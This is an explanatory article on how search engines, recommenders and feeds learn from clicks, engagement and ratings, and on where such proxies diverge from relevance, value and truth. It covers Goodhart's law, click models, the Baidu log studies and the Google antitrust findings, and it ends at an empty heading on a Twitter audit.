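# Engagement and Price Signals as Proxies for Correctness in Learning Systems

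## What does it mean to learn from clicks, prices and ratings?

A learning system changes its future outputs in response to recorded feedback on its past ones. Examples include search engines, automated share-trading systems and recommenders, the programs that choose what appears in a social media feed or on the front page of an online shop. AI chatbots also do this during training. Most of the feedback records what people did, such as clicking a link, watching to the end, selling their shares or leaving four stars, and very little of it records whether the output was right. Engineers use it anyway because it is plentiful and easy to collect. The feedback then serves as a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for the target, which is whatever the system ought to get right.

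The substitution works well enough that very large businesses run on it. It can also fail without leaving any trace in the data.

### The learning cycle

When someone types a query into a search engine, the engine returns ten links and logs which one the person clicks. At the next update, it raises the scores of pages that drew clicks, so the next person with the same query sees a different order. A trading system or a chatbot in training repeats the same cycle of producing an output, recording a reaction and updating, but the trading system learns from profits and the chatbot from ratings.

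*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a simulation study of recommenders, describes the cycle formally. The recommender estimates how relevant each item is to each user and shows the user the few items with the highest scores. The user picks one of these, or independently picks an item they already know about, and the recommender retrains on the result. Only recommended items receive feedback, as *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out, so retraining amplifies whatever skew put them on the list. A good item that scores low early on by chance may never get the feedback it needs to raise its score.

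This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data it learns from next. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated one with Amazon shopping data. Each shopper's purchases became more varied over time, while demand across the whole shop concentrated on a few popular items. The size of the effect in a real shop is still unknown.

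Sometimes a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, a navigation app names the fastest route, and the route jams because enough drivers take it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which repeated retraining settles in such cases. The model then fits the outcomes that result from acting on its own predictions, which is a weaker property than being right. A recommender could predict clicks very well on a feed it produced, even if the feed were poor.

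### Four signals and four targets

The most plentiful signal is engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, shares, replies and return visits. When someone stops scrolling to watch a video, for example, the log records how many seconds they watched. Definitions of engagement differ. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, defines it as an action that a user takes on an item, and counts return visits separately as "retention". *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) also requires that the behaviour be of a kind that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. It seems better to leave that condition out, since whether engagement correlates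 with value is the question in dispute.

Prices are another signal. A seller whose second-hand phone sits unsold at £300 but goes within an hour at £200 learns something about what buyers will pay. Human ratings are answers to a direct question, such as the stars a customer gives a plumber or a reply to a platform's survey asking whether a post was worth the time. Automatic checks test a result without asking for anyone's opinion, as when a crossword app turns the grid green once every letter is correct. AI developers train models on human ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and on automatic checks, which they call verifiable rewards.

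"Correct" also has several meanings. Suppose a web page claims that a food supplement cures colds, when in fact it does nothing for them. The page is relevant to someone searching for cold remedies, even though the claim is false. Whether it has value to the user on reflection depends on whether they are later glad to have read it, which may change if they learn that the claim is false. The worth of shares in the company that makes the supplement depends on future profits, and so on how many people keep buying it. If enough people believe the false claim, a high share price can be correct.

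Relevance, value on reflection, factual truth and the worth of an asset are therefore separate targets, and a signal that tracks one may fail to track another. Some kinds of engagement are also better evidence of value than others. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) describes a system on Twitter that treated a click on "See less often" as a sign that the user did not value a tweet, and used it to estimate how much evidence of value other behaviours gave. Retweets gave more than replies, and replies more than clicks. The developers reasonably declined to judge the system by engagement figures, because if engagement and value differ, a rise in engagement cannot show that value rose.

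### A song and a medical claim

A listener who plays a song forty times almost certainly likes it. Here the system is trying to learn the listener's own taste. The listener is the authority on that taste, and each play is decent evidence of it.

Suppose a reader of the supplement page clicks, buys the supplement, recovers within a week (as people with colds do) and leaves five stars. The click, the purchase and the rating are all sincere, but none of them is evidence of whether the supplement works. Economists call this kind of product a credence good, meaning that an expert can judge its quality but the buyer cannot, often even after using it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives car repairs and medical treatment as examples. A driver whose car runs again knows that the fault is gone, but not whether the car needed a new engine. The paper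 also cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a physician's relative, which suggests that people who can judge whether they need surgery buy less of it. *Contesting fake news* (2025) extends the category to news, because readers mostly cannot verify what they read.

Asking people directly does not solve the problem. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from a site where doctors answer patients, generated answers with a language model, and had four physicians grade them. The physicians put 44% of the model's answers in the low-accuracy group. Lay participants then read a mixture of doctors' and model answers without knowing the source. They identified the source about half the time, no better than guessing, and rated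 the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers. The model was old, but the finding is about the readers. A system that learned from their ratings would have had almost nothing to separate bad medical advice from a doctor's.

Likes appear to be a weak indicator of whether a health claim is true, and on some topics worse videos seem to get more of them. *Gut Health Claims and Monetization Features on TikTok* (Vu, Garcia-Rogers et al., 2026) examined one video from each of 174 creators and found that videos with poor or moderate health claims drew about three times the likes expected of videos with high-quality claims. Only 21 videos were in the high-quality group, and reviewers agreed only moderately on quality, so this estimate is uncertain. *Quality and reliability of cancer- and tumor-related videos on YouTube* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026), a review of 54 studies,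 found several in which the worse videos were more popular. But *Insufficient Quality of Mental Health Information on German-Speaking TikTok*, a study of 177 videos, found no significant correlation between correctness and either views or likes.

### Bias, noise and the size of the crowd

A simple model covers all these cases:

signal = target + bias + noise

Noise is whatever varies by accident from one person to the next, such as when one viewer is in a hurry or another clicks by mistake. Bias is whatever pushes the signal the same way for everybody, such as a catchy headline. If n people react independently, averaging their reactions leaves the bias unchanged but shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many people give a tenth of the noise.

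Suppose 30% of the people who see a correct page click on it, and 33% of the people who see a wrong but catchier page click on that one. If n people see each page, the standard error of the gap between the two click rates is √(0.30 × 0.70/n + 0.33 × 0.67/n). This measures how much the observed gap typically differs from the true one by chance.

| Viewers per page | True gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
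|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 points | 6.6 points | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 2.1 points | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 3 points | 0.66 points | 4.6 |
| 100,000 | 3 points | 0.21 points | 14 |

With 100 viewers each, the gap is under half a standard error, and the correct page would still win about three trials in ten. With 100,000 each, it has no realistic chance of winning, so more data makes the system more likely to choose the wrong page. This mistake can't be detected from the log, because the table would be identical if the correct page were the one at 33%. The cycle then makes the error worse, because the winning page moves up the list and people click higher results more, regardless of relevance (position bias).

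A bias that is the same for every item does not change their ranking. If two pages are equally catchy, for example, the better one still ranks higher. But when the bias varies between items, comparisons can be wrong as well as the absolute numbers. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared two very large surveys with official vaccination records. Both surveys overestimated uptake by amounts that differed from state to state, so their rankings of the states barely agreed with the official ranking (rank correlations of 0.31 and 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement).

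Statisticians call this the big data paradox, which Xiao-Li Meng summarizes as "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found that an online survey in India with a median of 25,000 respondents was about as accurate as a random sample of 2. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found that in a large poll before the 2024 US presidential election, the states with bigger samples had bigger errors in Donald Trump's predicted vote share. The bias in these surveys comes from who chooses to answer. Clicks have the same problem, since a minority of users does most of the clicking, and catchy headlines bias them further.

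### Goodhart's law

So far the bias has been a fixed property of each page. It does not stay fixed once somebody starts to pursue the signal. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version of Goodhart's law runs: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." ("Target" there means the number that people chase, which is the proxy.)

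Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. Garrabrant's examples, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2018), all concern height and basketball skill, which are correlated in ordinary life.

- Regressional: choosing the items with the highest proxy also chooses those whose proxy most overstates the target. A random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who is 6'3".
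- Extremal: very high values of the proxy lie outside the range in which anyone observed the correlation. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: raising the proxy by a route that bypasses the target leaves the target where it was. Practising basketball will not make anyone taller.
- Adversarial: people with aims of their own learn what the proxy is and arrange to score well on it. Hopeful players lie about their height.

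*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the list's "adversarial" category is too broad to be much use, and that the regressional variant does not feel like what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit. If the proxy is the target plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width, an item that scores 4 points above average has an expected target value 2 points above average, and one that scores 8 has an expected value of 4. The score overstates the item's value, but picking the top scorer is still the best policy. Yet no amount of data removes this variant. A large enough number of users eliminates the noise in each page's click rate, but the pages still differ in catchiness, so a ranking by clicks favors catchy pages as well as good ones.

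El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of selecting harder on a proxy depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how common extreme discrepancies are. When enormous discrepancies are common enough compared with enormous merit, items with such discrepancies fill the top of the ranking. Further optimisation then does nothing for the goal in the weak form of Goodhart's law, and works against it in the strong form.

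Optimisation pressure is how strongly a system is pushed towards outputs that score high on its proxy. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that the gap between proxy and quality widens as this pressure increases, even if nobody intends it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance on the target. Both statements hold in the bell-curve case, where the gap doubles from 2 points to 4 while the target keeps rising. A correlation measured under ordinary conditions does not show whether a proxy will behave this way. The proxy needs to be tested under the pressure it will face in use, which for clicks means testing it on the pages that rank highest once their writers know that clicks raise a page's rank.

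## How do search engines learn relevance from clicks?

A search engine is meant to rank pages by relevance, with the page that best serves the searcher at the top. Traditionally, developers paid people to grade pages for sample queries and then fit the ranking program to those grades. Clicks cost almost nothing and are always current, whereas grades are expensive and go out of date, since the best page for "presidential election" changes every few years.

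Position bias makes click logs hard to interpret. The top result may get most of the clicks because the ranking is excellent, or because users click whatever comes first even when the ranking is poor.

### Watching people search

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, separated these explanations by recording where people looked. Students at Cornell University used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, while a camera tracked their eyes. The first phase showed Google's results in their normal order and gave usable recordings of 29 students. In the second, with 16 students, software swapped the top two results for some students and reversed the whole list for others. None of them suspected that the results had been changed. Separate judges then ranked the result snippets (the title,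 extract and address) by how promising they looked.

The students looked at the first and second results about equally often, but clicked the first far more. The most informative cases are those where the judges preferred one of the top two snippets and the student clicked only one. In these cases, across the normal and swapped lists combined, students chose the first result 34 times out of 36 when it was better, and still chose it 15 times out of 24 when the second was better. Relevance affected their choices, but often not enough to overcome rank. The paper calls this trust bias, because students seemed to trust Google's order over their own reading of the snippets.

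It also found a quality bias, meaning that people's clicks depend on what else is on the page. Students with reversed lists clicked on snippets that the judges had ranked lower (an average rank of 3.27, against 2.67 for the other students). A click therefore shows at most that a result looked like the best of those the person saw. The sample was small and came from one university, and nearly all the students were regular Google users, so the size of either bias could easily differ elsewhere.

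Comparisons between results were more reliable. If someone skips the first two results and clicks the third, they probably preferred the third to both. Preferences inferred this way agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. The rule did about as well on the swapped and reversed lists. When judges graded the pages instead of the snippets, the inferred preferences agreed with them 78.2% of the time, and the judges agreed with each other 86.4% of the time.

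Another rule, that a clicked result is more relevant than the unclicked one just below it, looked even more accurate on normal lists, at 84.1%. But the rule would have been 62.4% accurate even if users had always blindly clicked the first link, because Google's order was already good. On reversed lists, the rule's accuracy fell to 70%.

In *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, Chapelle and Zhang (2009) point out that every preference the skip rule produces favours a lower result over a higher one. A program trained only on these preferences therefore tends to learn the reverse of the current ranking. To use all the clicks, engineers need a model of what leads people to click.

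### Three models of a click

A click model describes how someone works through a results page, and engineers estimate its unknown quantities from the log. In the position-based model, a person clicks a result if they examine it and find it attractive:

P(click) = P(examined) × P(attractive)

The first factor depends only on the rank and the second only on the result and the query, so the model ignores the other results. Chapelle and Zhang give the example of British users searching for "myspace", then a popular social network. When www.myspace.com was at the top, it drew clicks in 97% of searches, but when it was second, below the equally good uk.myspace.com, it drew clicks in only 11%. On average, a result drew about twice as many clicks in first place as in second. A model that adjusted only for position therefore used the searches where www.myspace.com ranked lower to predict that it would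 draw clicks in 21% of searches at the top.

The cascade model takes the results above into account. The person starts at the top, clicks the first attractive result and leaves. If aᵢ is the chance that result i attracts someone who examines it, then:

P(click on result i) = aᵢ × (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aᵢ₋₁)

If people read down the results and stop at the first one they click, three equally good results that each attract half of the people who see them would be clicked in 50%, 25% and 12.5% of searches. This model explains the myspace figures, but it allows only one click per search, so it doesn't account for people who click a page, find it useless and come back for another.

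Chapelle and Zhang's own model, a dynamic Bayesian network, allows for that person. (The name means a probability model of a sequence of steps, some of them hidden.) It runs as follows:

1. The person examines the top result.
2. They click it with probability a, the appeal of the snippet.
3. If they click, the page satisfies them with probability s, and the search ends.
4. If they are not satisfied, they examine the next result with probability γ, and otherwise give up.

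The relevance of a result is then a × s, the chance that someone who examines it ends up satisfied. Suppose a catchy snippet attracts clicks from 60% of the people who examine it, but its page satisfies only 20% of those who click, while a dull snippet attracts 30% and its page satisfies 80%. The catchy result has twice the click rate, but its relevance is 0.12, half the dull result's 0.24.

The log does not record satisfaction, so the model infers it from what people do after a click. In a simplified version where nobody gives up (γ = 1), the satisfaction estimate s is roughly the share of a page's clicks that were the last click of the search. The full model fitted best with γ = 0.9 and predicted 95% for www.myspace.com as the top result.

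Its estimates were also useful for ranking. A program trained only on them scored 4% lower than one trained only on editors' grades, while a program trained on both scored 2% higher. Separating appeal from satisfaction helped only a little. Ranking by appeal alone lowered the score by 0.5%, which could be due to chance, but the loss grew to 1.2% when the model included clicks elsewhere on the page, such as on the "next" button.

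### Dividing by the chance of being seen

The position-based formula also works backwards. Dividing a result's click rate by its chance of being examined gives its appeal. Here are two results, each shown 1,000 times:

| | Rank 1 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 240 | 100 |
| Share of people who examine it | 80% | 20% |
| People who examine it | 800 | 200 |
| Corrected appeal | 240/800 = 0.30 | 100/200 = 0.50 |

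The result at rank 4 has fewer than half the clicks, but it appeals more to the people who see it, so the order should reverse. During training, engineers make the same correction through inverse propensity weighting, which divides each click by its "propensity", the chance that the result was examined. A click at rank 1 counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 clicks and one at rank 4 as 1/0.2 = 5. If the position-based model holds and the propensities are right, the weighted clicks average out to the true appeal, however the old ranking arranged the pages.

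Propensities are hard to estimate because an ordinary log doesn't record what people looked at. Using the average click rate at each rank instead exaggerates position bias, as Demsyn-Jones (2024) shows in *Position Bias in Features*, because better pages tend to sit higher and would draw more clicks at any rank. In the example above, this error could wrongly reverse the order. If 40% of people examine rank 4, the page there has a corrected appeal of 0.25 and the original order was right. The order should reverse only if fewer than a third of people examine that rank.

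A better method is to show the same page at different ranks and compare its click rates. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, worked out what data this requires. If every page always appears at the same rank, more data alone does not help, because a low click rate at rank 4 could mean that few people look there or that the pages there are less relevant. Either some pages must move between ranks, with these moves linking all the ranks, or similar pages must appear at different ranks.

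Even then, if the model is somewhat wrong about how people behave, a search engine that consistently puts certain pages in certain places can amplify the error. A good ranking is consistent in this way, so it produces poor data for learning relevance from clicks. Randomly shuffling some results would improve the data but would give some users worse results.

The correction also adds noise. Dividing a click rate by 0.2 multiplies its standard error by five. In the example, the standard error at rank 4 grows from 0.9 to 4.7 percentage points, while at rank 1 it grows only from 1.4 to 1.7. The corrected gap of 20 points is about four times its standard error, so the reversal is fairly reliable. With 100 views per result instead of 1,000, the gap would be only 1.3 times its standard error.

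The correction is least reliable for new pages. A page shown once at rank 4 and clicked gets a corrected appeal of 5, even though appeal should not exceed 1. If new pages keep arriving, a few lucky ones will keep reaching the top. Engineers often cap the weights to prevent this, but capping brings back some of the bias. In Demsyn-Jones's analysis, corrected click rates gave nearly the best possible ranking under ideal conditions but could do worse than raw click rates in several other scenarios.

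Even a perfect correction leaves some errors, because it estimates only how often people would click a result if everyone examined it. Trust bias remains, since people who examine both of the top two results are still more likely to click the first. Errors also remain on questions that users cannot judge, such as whether a supplement cures colds. The satisfaction step in Chapelle and Zhang's model does not correct errors of this second kind, because a reader who believes the page stops searching, and the model counts that reader as satisfied.

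### The test on Baidu's logs

Most of the early evidence for these corrections came from simulations. Researchers took pages that experts had already graded, generated artificial clicks from a formula like the one above, and found that the correction undid the bias. However, this kind of test assumes that real users follow the formula.

Baidu, the Chinese search engine, made a harder test possible by releasing the logs of 1.2 billion search sessions, together with experts' grades for the results of about 7,000 queries. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) trained ranking programs on part of these logs, with and without several standard corrections. Position bias was strong under different methods of estimating it, and the corrected programs predicted clicks better than the uncorrected ones. But the corrections brought little or no improvement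 when the rankings were compared with the experts' grades. The choice of training objective and page features mattered far more.

The team also trained language models from scratch on the clicks. They measured quality by adding up the experts' grades for the top ten results, with more weight on higher places. A random order scores about 6.7. The best model, which learned from uncorrected clicks by comparing the results within each list, scored 8.48. Inverse propensity weighting lowered that to 7.45. In a version that learned from each result separately, weighting lowered the score from 7.25 to 6.30, which is worse than random.

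There are several possible reasons, and the study could not choose between them:

- The programs learned from clicks on the top ten results, while the experts also graded pages from much further down. Telling good pages from excellent ones is different from telling good pages from bad ones.
- Only about 13% of the graded queries appeared in the training data.
- Baidu's own ranking was already strong, which makes rank and relevance hard to separate. *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models* (2024) reconstructed that ranking and found that this entanglement is likely.
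- Experts and users may simply want different pages.

Later work on the same logs has found small gains. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) confirmed that correcting for position alone does no better than using raw clicks. They found that about two-thirds of the sessions with any clicks had exactly one, and nearly all the rest had two. People stop once they have what they need, so they leave many relevant results unclicked even after seeing them. A method that allowed for this scored 0.502 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.495 for raw clicks. *RewardRank* (2025) also reports better results than the methods Hager and colleagues tested. It seems that position bias is real, but that correcting for it at a search engine with a good ranking does little about the other ways clicks differ from relevance.

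Relevance labels from language models are a new alternative to clicks. In *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) had a language model label 2.6 million pairs of queries and pages. This took between 6 and 52 hours depending on the method, or roughly $40 to $330 at the hardware price they quote. Programs trained on clicks did better on frequent queries, while those trained on the model's labels did better on the rest.

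Their explanation is that a language model can tell whether a page's text matches the query, while clicks also reflect authority and quality, which the text may not reveal. When many pages match, as they do for a common query, those qualities decide which is best. Combining the two sources worked better than using either alone. Click data from the top ten results also contain few examples of truly irrelevant pages. Adding some improved the click-trained programs, which supports the first explanation for the disappointing results above.

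### What clicks do inside Google

Outsiders knew little about how Google used clicks until the antitrust case *United States v. Google*. In August 2024, a federal court ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The court's findings draw on Google's internal documents and its engineers' sworn testimony.

A central part of Google's ranking is a system called Navboost, which records which results people clicked after each query. One internal document describes it as historically among the most powerful components of the ranking. Google's click data also includes how quickly someone returns to the results page, which is a clue to whether the result satisfied them, something Chapelle and Zhang's model also estimates. Google also uses its records of queries and clicks to correct spelling and to decide which pages to revisit and how often.

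Navboost learns from 13 months of user data. Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much, because Google receives nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile.

Google's newer ranking signals need less click data. Older systems trained on up to a trillion examples, while systems such as RankBrain and RankBERT, which generalise from queries with many clicks to queries with few, needed about a billion. Google then added MUM, a large language model trained on web text and some clicks. None of these replaced Navboost. Google combines their scores with Navboost's, which can still be better at keeping results fresh.

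Clicks are useful for a query like "why are flags at half-mast", where the right page depends on what happened that morning, because they reflect the change once enough people have searched. Google's engineers also wanted to keep a system they could understand. A former senior engineer testified that user data would still have a role in five or ten years, though perhaps a smaller one.

The value of an extra click depends on how many clicks a search engine already has. Witnesses agreed that returns diminish, but the court found that the point at which they do so is "far from established". There is unlikely to be a single point for all queries, because some are searched far more often than others. If 30% of people click a certain result, the standard error of the measured click rate is 11 percentage points after 16 searches and 3 after 256. Google and Bing both have more than enough data for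 a query that millions of people type, but for a rare query, sixteen times the traffic can turn a useless estimate into a usable one.

Rare queries also make up about a third of all searches and 90% of all distinct queries, according to a Google document cited in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which set the remedies in the case. An expert who compared 3.7 million distinct phrases typed into Google and Bing over a week found that 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

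Those figures show that Google has more data, but not how much that data improves its results. The court found that Bing's quality on desktop computers was comparable to Google's, despite the gap in data. But it also accepted a 2021 Apple study in which Google's lead was largest on rare queries, where an advantage from data should appear. Neither comparison separates the effect of clicks from the effects of Google's larger index and other investments. If language models can label rare queries well, as the Baidu experiments suggest, Google's advantage on those queries may shrink.

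### Human raters

Google can't measure the bias in its click logs from the logs alone, so it also pays people to rate results. It combines their ratings into a quality score called IS (information satisfaction), which it uses to compare its results with those of Bing and DuckDuckGo. Raters can assess pages that hardly anyone has clicked, and can judge the page itself instead of its snippet.

Chapelle and Zhang found that their click-based estimates and editors' grades disagreed on 20% of pairs of pages. Some of these disagreements were editors' mistakes, and in others users knew something the editors did not. For the query "adobe", editors favoured the company's home page, but most users wanted the link to Acrobat Reader, its program for opening documents. For "travel insurance", editors preferred small specialist insurers, while users clicked on big brands for which travel insurance was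 a sideline. Users know best what they meant by "adobe", but their preference for a familiar brand is weak evidence that its insurance is good.

Ratings are therefore most useful where their errors differ from those of clicks. On medical claims, raters without medical expertise can make the same errors as the users who click.

A 2020 experiment at Google shows why a company might want ratings even if its business is doing well. For about three months, Google deliberately made some of its results worse by one point on the IS score, about twice the drop it estimated would come from removing Wikipedia from the index. Search revenue fell by between 0.66% and 0.99%. The court treated this as evidence of monopoly power, since users had little reason to leave or nowhere to go. The small drop also means revenue was a very insensitive measure of quality. A Google executive warned that the relationship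 might not stay linear, and that a much larger drop in quality could drive away many more users.

### Who gets the click data

Better results attract more users, whose clicks improve the results further. This feedback loop also affects competition between search companies. A US court found that Google had unlawfully strengthened it by paying browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make Google the default. About half of all searches reached Google through these agreements, so rivals did not get the data from those searches.

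In September 2025 the court ordered Google to share some of its search index and user-interaction data with qualified competitors, though not its advertising data. It refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default placement. The judgment lasts six years. The court also extended the remedies to AI chatbots in some respects, because people use chatbots and search engines to look up the same kinds of information. The head of ChatGPT had testified that just over half of what its users want depends on rare queries.

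Both sides have appealed. The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling but overturn the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the ruling thrown out, arguing that it won its position lawfully by competing on merit, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026. They are still arguing in the lower court over what the remedies require. Google says there that the enforcers' proposals go beyond the court's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

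A rival using Google's shared click data would still face the problems described above. The clicks come from people looking at Google's rankings, so they reflect position bias from those rankings and users' trust in Google. To correct for this, the rival would need to know each result's rank and have enough pages that appeared at different ranks. Even so, a small search engine would probably gain a lot from the data, because the first few clicks on a query reduce the noise most.

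The European Commission went further in July 2026 and ordered Google to share search data with rivals (SiliconANGLE, *EU orders Google to share search data with rivals*, 2026). Rival search engines and AI chatbots get daily records for five years at prices based on cost, according to Rijo's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026). The records include the user's location down to the level of a small region, which matters because the right answer to "best restaurants near me" changes over short distances.

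Google had tried to exclude more than 90% of distinct queries from the shared data. By its own figures, rare queries make up about that share, so the exclusion could have removed most of the data rivals lack. But rare queries are also the hardest to share safely, since an unusual search can identify the person who made it. Google challenged the order in court on September 29, 2026, warning of "irreversible harm", according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). Google cites privacy risks and has asked the EU court in Luxembourg to suspend the order, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

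## Does engagement track what users value and what is true?

When someone opens a social media app, a program has to predict which posts they would want to see. Unlike a search engine, it has no query to work from, so it relies mainly on engagement, which may track neither what the user values on reflection nor what is true.

### How a feed is ranked

Large platforms mostly use the same recipe. For each post, a program predicts the probability that this user will reply, share, like and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

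score = w(reply) × P(reply) + w(retweet) × P(retweet) + w(like) × P(like) + …

Twitter (now X) published much of its ranking code in March 2023. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026), the system gathered about 1,500 candidate tweets for each visit, roughly half from accounts the user followed. A neural network then predicted the user's reactions. In ranking, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5, so one percentage point of reply probability counted as much as 27 points of like probability.

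In August 2026 X published new weights, with the reply weight cut to 5. Here is what that change alone would do to two invented posts:

| | Argument about a football manager | Photo of a lighthouse |
|---|---|---|
| P(reply) | 4% | 1% |
| P(retweet) | 1% | 5% |
| P(like) | 5% | 40% |
| Score with reply weight 13.5 | 0.575 | 0.385 |
| Score with reply weight 5 | 0.235 | 0.300 |

Both rows of scores use the same predictions, but the argument ranks first under the old reply weight and the photo ranks first under the new one. The order flips at a reply weight of about 7.2.

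Real formulas have more terms than this. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the August release made copying a post's link worth 40 likes. Some weights are negative. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed the large penalty for posts likely to draw a "not interested" click, since it lets users steer the feed away from what they don't want. The weights also change often. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, an X user who follows the code releases, counts four increases in the "not interested" penalty between August and December 2026. By December, the penalty outweighed about 79 likes.

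Engineers can check the predictions against what users later do, but not the weights, because a weight is a judgment about how much a reaction is worth. The earlier Twitter study that used "See less often" clicks found retweets to be better evidence of value than replies, yet the 2023 formula gave replies 13.5 times the weight of retweets. Twitter may have had other reasons, such as wanting more conversation on the site, but those weights are hard to read as estimates of value to the user.

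### Impulse and reflection

People often do things they would rather not have done. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

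Their model splits the user into an impulsive side and a reflective side, and treats the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones. The user consumes items one after another, and four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item while the reflective side still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side wants another.
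- p is the chance that an item grips the impulsive side, so that the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. The paper calls this "moreishness".

At first the user wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W to the user. Then the reflective side has had enough, but the user leaves only when an item fails to grip the impulsive side. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs the user W. Adding the phases gives:

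expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected value is negative, the reflective side decides not to open the app at all. With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the results are:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

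If a platform kept making its content more moreish, sessions would grow by half, and then the user would leave. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that when only moreishness (p) varies, the level that maximises session length always gives the user zero value.

Sessions can also grow because the content holds the user's considered interest for longer. If this raises q to about 0.93 while p stays at 0, the average session is again about 14 items, but its value is about 7 instead of 1. The platform can't tell from session length alone which kind of growth it has achieved.

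Moreishness is not always bad, either. Suppose more gripping items are also somewhat more enjoyable, so that v rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 increase in p. The value of a session then climbs from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, and falls to zero just before p = 0.9. Engagement rises throughout, so it is a good guide to value only up to p = 0.5.

The platform's only goal in this model is to make its users happy. It fails because it infers what users prefer from what they do, so removing the profit motive would not fix the problem. The model doesn't show how much real scrolling belongs to the second phase. It also assumes that users correctly judge whether a visit is worthwhile on average. If they do, return visits are better evidence of value than session length, but they are still coarse, because a user who gets a value of 1 comes back just as a user who gets 7 does.

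Engagement can mislead even when users have perfect self-control. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that offers two items at a time. Everyone mildly likes popular items, while a small minority loves niche items and most people dislike them. Engagement records whether the user picked something, not how much they enjoyed it. If the minority is small enough, the platform maximises engagement by never showing niche items, so it never learns which users would have loved them.

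The proposed alternative starts with one item of each kind and drops the niche one if the user's choices suggest little interest. In one setting, where the platform gives future visits nearly as much weight as present ones, this policy lowers engagement by 1.2% and raises value to users by 51%. For a platform that considers only the present visit, it lowers engagement by 10.6%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but a gain in value much larger than the loss in engagement is plausible wherever a few people would get a lot from something that most people would skip.

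### The Twitter audit

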